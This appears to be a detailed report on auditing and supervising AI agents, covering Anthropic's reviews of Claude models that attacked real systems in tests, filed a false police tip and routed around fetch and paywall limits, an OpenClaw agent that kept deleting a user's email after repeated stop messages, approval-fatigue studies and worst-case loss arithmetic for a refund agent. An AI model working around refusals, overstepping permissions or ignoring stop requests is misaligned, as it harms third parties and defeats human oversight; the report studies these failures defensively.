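The scan found the four known incidents again, but this is only modest evidence that it would find others. A scan that caught half of all such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The initial scan also discarded about 472 million transcripts, which could include some where a model used the internet through a tool whose output contained no address.

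The result also doesn't give a rate of misconduct. The four incidents took up seven runs, but many of the 481 million transcripts came from tasks in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so dividing seven by 481 million would produce a reassuring number with little meaning.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

The July report also argued that the models had acted as they did because Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning, which regularly described the internet as simulated. The report judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment, meaning how well their conduct matches what their developers intend.

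By September Anthropic had changed its view. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. Its staff had since read the transcripts more thoroughly, rerun parts of them with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. They concluded that Claude had tended to disregard or misread signs that the internet was real, which the company called biased reasoning, and had been willing to risk harm to complete its task, which it called recklessness.

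Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. The research model usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran the episode, so its original decision to stop, which the July report had treated as cautiously encouraging, may have been luck.

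The July account of the models' *actions* has held up much better. Both reports describe the same three incidents, the same targets and the same malicious package, because tool calls and their results could establish those facts. A quick review can reasonably report within days what an agent did. It should leave open why the agent did it until somebody has tested an explanation, particularly when the first explanation also makes the company's product look better.

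### The October report

The break-ins were serious enough that a search for similar cases could pass over lesser ones. On 9 October the company published a further report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of less severe behaviour. Claude had:

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
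- worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used services that shorten web addresses to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch pages

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) gives the fullest account of how these cases came to light. Most came from the review that began in July. Anthropic first extended it from cybersecurity tests to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including tests that deliberately allowed this. It searched those runs for incidents as severe as the break-ins and found none. It then searched for milder cases and found some. The same kind of transcript can therefore pass one search and be flagged in another, depending on what reviewers look for.

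Someone outside Anthropic also noticed the address-shortening behaviour. The operator of da.gd, a service that shortens addresses, contacted the company, so finding at least part of that case probably didn't depend on the transcript search.

In the best-known case, no outsider complained. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

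Police learned of the tip only when Anthropic notified them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after Claude sent it, which includes the time taken both to find the tip and to report it. The police then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), nobody had forwarded it to police. The spam label kept a false lead from wasting detectives' time, but it also made people less likely to notice the tip and ask who had sent it.

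A search for breaches of the agent's instructions could easily have missed this case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions banned purchases, logins, new accounts, entering personal data and destructive submissions, but did not forbid submitting forms. A search for every form sent to an outside website would have found the tip, along with many harmless submissions, and an AI reader could then have compared what Claude wrote with what was on the page.

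Fortune also reports that Anthropic classed most of the October behaviours as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Reviewers can search for this pattern by looking for a refusal followed by another route to the same result. For example, the retailer's payment system might refuse a $300 refund because it exceeds the $200 limit, and the refund agent might then issue two $150 refunds for the same order. Each payment looks normal by itself. A rule that connects them to the refusal would find the workaround, provided the log keeps refused calls and gives all three records the same task number.

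Outsiders have few ways to check how complete these reviews are. Rijo notes that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers can't calculate how often the behaviours occurred. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to Anthropic on 2 September that the company had not released the logs he requested or said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. METR has better access because its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

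In October, Anthropic was also still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and the training environments with internet access. Finding further cases there would not necessarily mean that its models had become worse, since searching more records for milder problems should turn up more of them.

### Four causes of a missed incident

When an incident comes to light late, the reviewer should establish why earlier reviews missed it, because each cause needs a different remedy.

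**Records out of scope.** The July search missed the January break-in because it didn't cover the batch containing the transcript. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an earlier, broader omission, in which the company built up monitoring of its internal coding agents but overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Reading the covered records more carefully would not have fixed either problem.

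Reviewers can find gaps in the list of records by checking it against a source that was not used to compile it. According to the July report, Anthropic and its partner could have examined network logs more thoroughly. Those logs would show traffic leaving a machine even if it was believed to be sealed. The retailer's reviewer could compare the sources searched with the inventory of agents and might find, for example, that the search left out the sub-agent that examines photographs of damage.

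**Sampling.** Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. A random sample of one transcript in ten would have had a 53% chance of missing all six of the runs found in July. A larger sample helps, but for rare and serious actions it is better to run at least a quick search over every record.

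When Anthropic tested new automated monitors on the known incidents, they missed one because its transcript misled them. A reviewer should therefore not rely on a single automated monitor, and should test each one on known incidents before trusting it when it finds none.

**Dismissed alerts.** Anthropic found that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives. These flags concerned faulty training environments, not the break-ins, and the environments then stayed in use for longer than they should have. Such faults were fairly common. During a month's freeze in the spring, the company flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using. If reviewers dismiss correct flags when faults are that common, they will probably do so more often when only one flag in 1,100 is correct.

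Anthropic responded by tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag. The retailer could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person reread a random sample. If 60 reread dismissals all prove correct, probably fewer than 5% of all dismissals are wrong. That error rate may be tolerable for $20 refunds, but a second person should read every alert about a bulk export or a deletion in the production database.

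## Supervision: when an action counts as unsupervised

An action is unsupervised if it takes effect before anyone who could stop it has examined it. A bulk export that triggers an alert is still unsupervised, because the agent has already exported the records by the time a second person reads the alert. The refund agent's August export was unsupervised, and so was every refund it issued that quarter, including those that a reviewer later read and found correct.

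### Approval, watching and review

Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they oversaw agents in four ways: setting limits beforehand, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. Limits determine what an agent can do, but setting them doesn't involve examining any particular action. A person can examine an action by approving it beforehand, either individually or as part of a plan, by watching the agent with the power to interrupt it, or by reviewing its work afterwards.

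Of approval, watching and later review, only approval reliably comes before an action takes effect. A clerk who sees a wrong refund appear on a screen can prevent the next one, but that one has already been paid. Watching counts as supervision only if there is time to cancel the action, for example if the email system holds each message for thirty seconds. Later review can lead somebody to repair the damage or restrict the agent, but it doesn't make the action supervised.

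An action counts as supervised only if a person sees it, understands it, has time to decide whether to allow it and can stop it. The person must see the tool call itself, since an agent's summary may leave out important details.

It can be hard for users to understand the actions they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the user can recognise the problem only by knowing how the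 agent made the file.

A clerk who reviews sixty refunds a minute has only one second to check each. A stop button doesn't help if it works only from a computer in another building. If any of the four conditions fails, the action is unsupervised, even if the log contains an approval.

### Five hard examples

An action is unsupervised if the person who clicked "approve" didn't read the request. The log entry looks the same as one for a careful approval, but its timing can reveal the difference. People in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took a median of 16 seconds to decide on an ordinary request, so someone who approves forty requests in a minute is very unlikely to have considered each one.

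One approval can also cover a hundred deletions, and all of them are supervised if the person has read the list of emails to be deleted. If the person only agrees to "clear out old mail" and the agent chooses the emails, none of the deletions is supervised. Standing rules raise the same problem. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered an entire programming language such as Python, which is close to allowing anything.

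If an alert goes out at 3 a.m. while the engineer is asleep, the agent's actions remain supervised only if it pauses, so that nothing takes effect until somebody has looked. If it carries on, its actions are unsupervised until somebody wakes up, reads the alert and stops it. The refund agent could issue 14,400 refunds between 3 and 7 a.m.

An action that another AI approves is also unsupervised, since no person has examined it. It may be safer than one that a tired person approved, so a reviewer should record the AI check separately. A company can also lose human approval of actions without deciding to, when a vendor changes a default setting. In August 2026 Anthropic made Auto mode, in which a model checks each action, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

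Finally, an agent might take a reversible action that somebody checks the next day. Suppose it enters the wrong address for a customer at five in the afternoon and a clerk corrects it at nine the next morning. If the warehouse sent a parcel at seven, the correction came too late. The change was unsupervised whether or not a parcel was sent. Reversibility limits the harm only if somebody checks the change before anyone relies on it. The retailer could make the change supervised by having the agent save it as a draft for the clerk to accept. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends steering agents towards drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever a task allows it.

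### Summer Yue's inbox

The researcher in the inbox incident that Yan recounts was Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment. In February 2026 she asked an agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. Her instruction, which Willison reproduces from her posts, ended "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox.

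Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the controlling program replaces older text with a shorter version to stay within the limit on how much the model can take in at once. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent started deleting emails.

A screenshot shows that Yue, messaging from her phone, asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that it had stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host". OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw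 AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The word "trash" in the command suggests that some of them may have been recoverable.

Prior approval failed because it depended on one sentence in the text the model was reading. The agent had permission to delete, so once that sentence was gone, nothing else stopped it from deleting without approval.

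She could only watch the commands on her phone, and at 6:00 she still had to ask what they were for. By 6:01 she understood enough to object, but the agent was working faster than she could examine each deletion, and she couldn't stop it until she reached the computer. The deletions were therefore unsupervised, even though she was an expert in the subject and was watching the screen.

Two days after Yue's post, the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026) announced a version that recognises more phrases as commands to stop. The release notes from OpenClaw (2026) list "stop openclaw" and an exact "do not do that" among the additions. They don't mention Yue, but two of her four messages match the added phrases, so the program had probably passed those messages to the model as ordinary text. Her message at 6:02, "Stop don't do anything", is not on the list. A list of phrases seems a poor way to stop an agent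 in an emergency, because people in a panic don't keep to set wording. A control that withdraws the agent's access to the mailbox would work whatever the user typed and however the model interpreted it.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", according to Fortune (2026). But her trial could not have revealed the problem, because she ran it on a small inbox, which never triggers compaction. A company that tests its approval step on ten records would miss the same problem.

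### How much autonomy people give agents

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's autonomy as how far its design lets it act without the user's involvement. On this view, developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest measurement of that choice in practice. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. Claude read each call in context and judged how risky it was, whether a person was involved and whether it was reversible. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible.

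These figures don't measure supervision as defined here, because a person can be "in the loop in some way" without having examined the action before it took effect. Anthropic treats 73% as an upper limit because its manual checks found that Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none, but rarely made the opposite mistake. The figures also don't show how many of the irreversible 0.8% had human involvement, so all of them could fall within the 27% of calls that had none.

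Even a small share of irreversible calls can affect many tasks. If they occurred at random, a 100-call task would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The share also depends on the type of work. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually undo a change to a file. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which the refund agent does all day.

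The study also covers only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could not tell real work from tests, or see whether a customer's staff checked the results later. The study sampled calls rather than agents, so agents that make many calls per task count for more.

Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in Claude Code, where it found that users supervise the agent differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to watching them, though it acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. An interruption shows that somebody was watching, but not that they acted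 in time. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

Supervision also decreased as tasks became more complex. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

### Whether people read what they approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August article. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people aren't reading the requests.

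Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 people who work in software how they handle permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

Anthropic tested behaviour directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also had a product to promote,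 Auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

People do better when checking is their main task. Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions when asked about every action. Some of their approvals may not have been mistakes. For example, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They split the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different screen.

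| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

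Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last gain, from the log to the statement of consequences, may be due to chance because the groups were so small. Even on the best screen, people who had nothing else to do approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. In real work, unsafe requests are far rarer than one in two, and people expect them less.

People who review an agent's work afterwards can also miss defects, even when they feel confident. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent that sometimes wrote code that passed the basic checks but had a hidden defect. The programmers missed the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they found it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8). So a reviewer should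 give little weight to a colleague's assurance that the agent's work looked fine, and more to how long the colleague spent on it and what they tested.

### Which actions should need approval

An agent can lose its instructions, as Yue's did, and requiring approval gives a person one more chance to refuse an action. In Yan's experiment, people who approved each action stopped more than half of the excessive ones. Without any check, all of the excessive actions would have gone through.

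The main objection is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they receive too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds. Approving requests without reading them may be worse than having no approval step if managers rely on it and leave out other safeguards.

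Anthropic's answer is Auto mode, in which a model does the checking. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in Auto mode. But users chose their own mode, possibly based on the task, so the difference may not be due to the mode. The model does worse on subtler cases than on plainly dangerous commands. In an earlier test, it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. It usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the employee had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

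A better reply to the objection is to reserve human approval for actions that are irreversible or involve a lot of money or data. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues for matching oversight to an action's impact in this way. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, limiting approval to those would reduce 1,000 requests to eight. People also seem more willing to scrutinise requests that matter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The researchers suggest stating in each request whether and how the action can be undone.

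Fewer requests won't be enough on their own, though. Anthropic's testers approved more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could explain much. In Yan's experiment, people with standing rules had fewer requests to answer, yet they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% for people asked about every action. The two groups weren't asked about quite the same actions, and a day of 18 actions is too short to test fatigue. Still, the remaining requests need to show the consequence as well as the command, and they should go to somebody whose job at that moment is to check them.

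It can also be hard to tell which actions belong on the list. Sending report.csv to an approved auditor and issuing a $40 refund both look minor, but a thousand such refunds total $40,000. The retailer could therefore require approval when a running total crosses a limit, as well as for single large actions.

### Marking the refund agent's actions

For each action, the reviewer asks who sees it before it takes effect, what that person sees, how long they have to stop it and how they would do so. If nobody can produce evidence for an answer, the reviewer marks the action as unsupervised. Here are the seven operations the refund agent used in its ninety days.

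| Action | Supervised? | Can the retailer undo it? | Is approval worth adding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read new messages | No | Nothing to undo | No |
| Open attachments | No | Nothing to undo | No |
| Look up one customer | No | Not if the data leaves the company | No |
| Export records in bulk | No | Not if the file leaves the company | Yes, since it happened only once |
| Send a message | No | No | Only if the address is not on the order |
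| Refund up to $200 | No | Rarely, once the customer has the money | For second refunds on an order, and above a daily total |
| Add a task to the queue | No | Only until the maintenance agent starts on it | If the task asks for a deletion |

All seven are unsupervised, because the retailer never required approval and nobody watches the agent work. The five unused permissions also count as unsupervised, since the agent could use them without waiting for anyone.

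If the agent issues 20,000 refunds a quarter and a clerk spends 33 seconds approving each one, the work would take about 180 hours, and the clerk would probably stop reading long before the end. The retailer could instead have the payment system hold every refund for an hour, so that a clerk could open the ones above $150 and cancel any that looked wrong. Only the refunds that the clerk examined within the hour would count as supervised.

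## Worst case: calculating the largest harm from access and limits

Nobody at the retailer checks the refund agent's actions before they take effect, so the reviewer must next estimate how much harm those actions could do before somebody stopped the agent. People use "worst case" for several different estimates of this harm. The table shows each one for the agent's refunds only.

| Estimate | Meaning | Example |
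|---|---|---|
| Worst conceivable outcome | Anything somebody can imagine, whether or not the agent's access allows it | The agent breaks into the retailer's bank and empties its accounts |
| Worst credible loss | The largest harm the agent's reach allows, under stated assumptions about which safeguards hold | $2.88 million, if nobody stops the refunds for four hours |
| Probable maximum loss | The amount that losses stay within in a stated share of incidents | $60,000, if 95% of incidents cost no more than that |
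| Expected loss | The average loss, counting each outcome by its probability | $600 a year, if a $60,000 incident happens once a century |

A reviewer can base most of a review on the worst credible loss, because they can calculate it from permissions, limits and response times without knowing how likely an incident is.

The term "probable maximum loss" comes from fire insurance. According to the documentation of Aggregate, a program for insurance calculations, underwriters in the early 1900s used it for the largest fire a building was likely to suffer if its critical protection systems worked. They used "maximum foreseeable loss" for the largest fire if those systems failed. For a large office building, the probable maximum loss might be four to six floors, and the maximum foreseeable loss might be the whole building.

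The term later became vague. McGuinness (1969), in *Is "Probable Maximum Loss" (PML) a Useful Concept?*, collected definitions from more than a hundred underwriters and executives, and no two fully agreed. McGuinness argued that the term is imprecise without a numerical probability, and that this probability should come from recorded losses. Insurers now often express the probability as a return period. If incidents occur λ times a year on average and a share S(x) of them cost more than x, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is 1 − e^(−λS(x)). The 100-year loss is the x that makes this chance 1%. If incidents occur once every two years on average, about 2% of them exceed the 100-year loss. The retailer would need records of hundreds of incidents to estimate that loss, and few companies have nearly that many for their agents.

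### Which safeguards to count

The two fire estimates differ only in whether the protection works, so an estimate is useless unless it states whether it assumes the protection works. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers a good model in its rules for plants that hold dangerous chemicals. EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* explains that a plant's worst-case estimate may count only passive safeguards, which work without anyone or anything having to act. The estimate can include a wall around a tank but not a scrubber, which is an active safeguard that cleans chlorine from escaping gas. The plant may count the scrubber only in a second, more likely scenario, and only if it can survive the event that caused the leak.

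The worst case starts from the largest amount in any one vessel or pipe. If a plant rule keeps a tank half empty, the plant may count the smaller amount because such rules have proved reliable in the past, according to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*. The plant must also record every safeguard it assumed and the effect it expected, according to the regulation as reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher.

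When calculating the worst case, the retailer can count a missing permission as a limit on the harm an agent could do. It can't count an alert, which helps only if the software notices the problem, a person is awake and the off switch works. It can reasonably count a daily spending cap if the payment system enforces it, the agent can't change it, and the system refuses payments when it can't check the total.

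An instruction to the agent shouldn't count at all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines blast radius as what one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a warning in the prompt doesn't reduce it. (Parisel's measure of the same name gives the distance between resources, so it can't replace this estimate.)

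The estimate must also state what has gone wrong with the agent, because safeguards that work against one cause may fail against another:

- **The agent is mistaken.** It might misread an outage and repeat every refund. A written instruction might have prevented the mistake, but nothing ensures that a mistake will be small.
- **An attacker has taken it over.** The attacker can pick the most harmful use of each permission and begin when staff are asleep. A filter on incoming email may help.
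- **The agent is pursuing a harmful aim of its own.** It has the same permissions as in a takeover, but a filter on strangers' emails is no protection.

### The calculation

The reviewer then works through five steps.

1. List every unsupervised action within the agent's reach, including what it can cause other agents to do.
2. For each action, find the most harmful use that the permission allows.
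3. Multiply the harm per action by the number of actions a minute and by the time to stop in minutes. If a reliable limit is lower than the result, use the limit.
4. Add harm that continues after the agent stops, and note any harm that nobody can undo.
5. Repeat the calculation with each safeguard removed in turn, and then with any safeguards that could fail together.

In step 3, the loss is the smaller of h × r × T and C, where h is the harm per action, r is the rate of actions, T is the time to stop and C is the limit.

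An overall risk score is a poor substitute for the first two steps, because an agent can have moderate scores on most factors and still have one disastrous permission. Dutta and Moharir found that 7 of the 13 open-source agents they assessed combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, yet under their six-factor score, only one agent rated "High" and none rated "Critical".

The permission that could do the most harm may also look minor. According to EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint*, a smaller quantity of a chemical can cause the worst case if it is hotter, under higher pressure or nearer the fence. Adding a task to a queue moves no money, but the refund agent's permission to do so could cost the retailer more than the refunds.

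The time to stop an agent covers noticing the problem, deciding what to do and cutting off access. It should come from a drill in which someone starts a harmless runaway agent in a test system and times the response. If the team that runs the agent estimates "five minutes", they are probably assuming everyone is at their desk.

Harm may continue after the agent is stopped. *Airlock* (2026) describes a test of a smart-home service in which a planning agent wrote a bad schedule. The schedule had already entered another agent's memory, and commands to the lamps continued after the alert. Stopping the whole team of agents protected the lamps but shut down the household's assistant. Blocking every device also stopped a separate agent that had never read the schedule. The time measured in step 3 therefore has to run until the last harmful effect ends, and the estimate has to include the disruption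 caused by a crude shutdown.

### The refund agent's payments

The payment system allows refunds of up to $200, at up to 60 a minute. If the agent goes wrong at 3 a.m. and nobody stops it until 7 a.m., the largest loss is

$200 × 60 × 240 = $2.88 million.

If somebody stops the agent within five minutes, the loss is at most $200 × 60 × 5 = $60,000. If the payment system enforces a daily cap of $20,000, the agent reaches it after 100 seconds and can't pay out any more that day.

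| Safeguards that hold, besides the 60-a-minute limit | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| $200 limit, daily cap, stop within 5 minutes | $20,000 |
| $200 limit, daily cap | $20,000 a day |
| $200 limit, stop within 5 minutes | $60,000 |
| $200 limit only, stop after 240 minutes | $2.88 million |
| None | Whatever the payment account holds |

The cap reduces the largest possible loss by $40,000 when the alert works and by $2.86 million when it doesn't. A retailer that could afford only one of the two safeguards should choose the cap, which also doesn't depend on anyone being awake. The cap would still allow ordinary refunds, which come to about $14,000 a day at 20,000 refunds a quarter and $64 each.

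The retailer can also limit the loss in the last row by keeping only $100,000 in the account that pays refunds, with no automatic top-up. The loss then can't exceed $100,000, even if every other limit fails.

A daily cap limits each day's loss but not the total. An incident that crosses midnight could cost $40,000. Bad refunds at an ordinary pace might go unnoticed for much longer, because they would trigger no alarm. Clinton cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. At $20,000 a day, losses over that period would total $1.34 million. The survey isn't about agents, and honest refunds would use up much of each day's allowance. Even so, the retailer also needs a monthly limit or a regular check of refunds against claims.

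Some safeguards can fail together. If the agent's controlling program both counts the day's refunds and sends the alerts, one fault could disable both, and the loss would go straight from $20,000 to $2.88 million. So the payment system, not the agent's own software, has to enforce the cap.

How much of the money the retailer might recover depends on why the agent issued the refunds. An agent that repeats refunds by mistake pays real customers, some of whom will return the money. A thief who takes over the agent profits only if the payment system will send refunds to a card the thief controls, so the reviewer should check whether the system restricts refunds to the card used for the order.

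### Customer records and the production database

The refund agent can export 200,000 customer records in one operation and send them out in one email. This can happen within a minute or so, so a five-minute response would come too late to stop it, and nobody can recall the data afterwards.

Without the export permission, and with a limit of 60 customer lookups a minute, the agent could expose 300 records in five minutes or 14,400 in four hours, and would need more than two days to look up every customer. Responding within five minutes would therefore limit the harm again. The retailer could also restrict email to the address on the order, but an attacker can get past that by placing an order, so the agent should also be unable to open any record except the one belonging to the person it is answering.

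Harm to the production database is harder to estimate because the refund agent can damage it only through the maintenance agent. If the maintenance agent would carry out any task in the queue, the worst credible loss is the whole database, and a single task could cause it. Switching off the refund agent after it had added that task wouldn't help, because the task would still be in the queue.

How bad that would be depends on the backups. If the retailer makes one every night and neither agent can change or delete it, a deletion would lose up to a day's orders, and the retailer would have to spend time restoring everything else. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises that no credential available to an agent should be able to delete or replace backups, or shorten how long the company keeps them, and warns that agents may be able to do these things indirectly. Slow damage could be worse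 than deletion. If false tasks changed a few addresses each day and the retailer kept backups for 30 days, after 40 days every backup would contain errors.

| Harm | Now, stopped after 5 minutes | Now, stopped after 240 minutes | With new limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | $60,000 | $2.88 million | $20,000 a day |
| Records exposed | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 in 5 minutes, or 14,400 in 240, without the export |
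| Production database | All of it | All of it | Only the corrections that the queue accepts |

The reviewer should keep these on three separate lines. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that there is no defensible way to convert an exposed customer record into dollars. Companies do price such losses when they buy insurance, but a single total would make it look as though saving enough on refunds could make up for losing customers' data.

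### Anthropic's four questions

Few companies will do this much arithmetic for every agent. Anthropic's security team starts with four questions, which Clinton sets out:

1. What untrusted content does the agent read? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter.
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it acts against the company's intentions?
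4. What can the company observe of its actions?

For the third question, Clinton's quick estimate is scope times severity. Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly, through an annoyance and a data exposure, to "a true incident". Neither has a number, so the estimate works more like a grid than a multiplication. The refund agent would correctly rate high on both, and rating it takes about a minute. But the grid leaves out how quickly harm accumulates and how long it continues, so it can't show how much a daily cap or a faster response would reduce the harm. It is best used to choose which agents need the full calculation.

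Clinton also writes that if an agent reads no untrusted content, the risk specific to agents is "near zero" and the company should move quickly. This seems too optimistic, since agents also overstep when nobody is attacking them, as the refund agent did in August.

Anthropic's incident-response agent is a good test of the four questions because the company wrote down its answers before the agent did something unexpected. Much of the work of responding to a security problem is opening a Slack channel, bringing in the right people and keeping records. Anthropic built the agent to do this work. It could use Slack, draft a Google document for the post-incident report, and read production logs, which contained no personal information.

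The team answered that the agent read only Anthropic's own logs and Slack messages, so an attacker would need an insider or a compromised account. The agent could write only new documents and Slack messages, and could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. Every action went to the company's security monitoring, where staff would see anything odd within minutes. The worst outcome the team could think of was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in an already restricted incident channel.

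After its November 2025 upgrade from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the agent found the cause of the incident in a stack trace, a record of the program steps that led to an error. It then unexpectedly asked another internal agent for a fix over Slack. That second agent could write code changes and upload them for human review. Anthropic has since made such requests a regular part of its incident response, with people watching the channel.

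### Whether the first estimate was wrong

Arguably, the estimate was right when Anthropic made it, and the agent then changed. Clinton attributes the new behaviour only to the model's greater intelligence, and the agent had never contacted the other agent before. The answer about log lines may have been an accurate forecast of what Opus 4 would do.

But the team had stated a worst outcome, which is a claim about what the agent could cause. Permission to post in Slack lets the agent send text to every other agent that reads Slack and acts on it. A reviewer who listed those agents would have found the one that writes code, whichever model was making the decisions. The first estimate therefore left out part of the agent's reach, and the upgrade revealed the omission. Clinton doesn't say when the code-writing agent joined Slack. If it joined after the first review, the estimate was sound at first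 and went out of date because that agent arrived, not because the model changed.

Clinton's revised worst outcome is that somebody uploads a code change containing a line from a production log. This assumes that the human reviewer would reject a harmful fix. Step 5 removes that safeguard, so the worst outcome becomes faulty code in production. A reviewer could plausibly approve a harmful fix, since few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command, although engineers reviewing production code are presumably more careful.

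The controls worked, as Clinton says, and there was no loss. But the estimate still needed correcting, and the company learned this from the agent's behaviour rather than from its own review.

### Failure modes and unsafe control

Engineers have older methods for finding the harms that belong in step 1. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component can fail and trace the causes and effects of each failure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes an extension that ranks the failures, usually by severity and probability.

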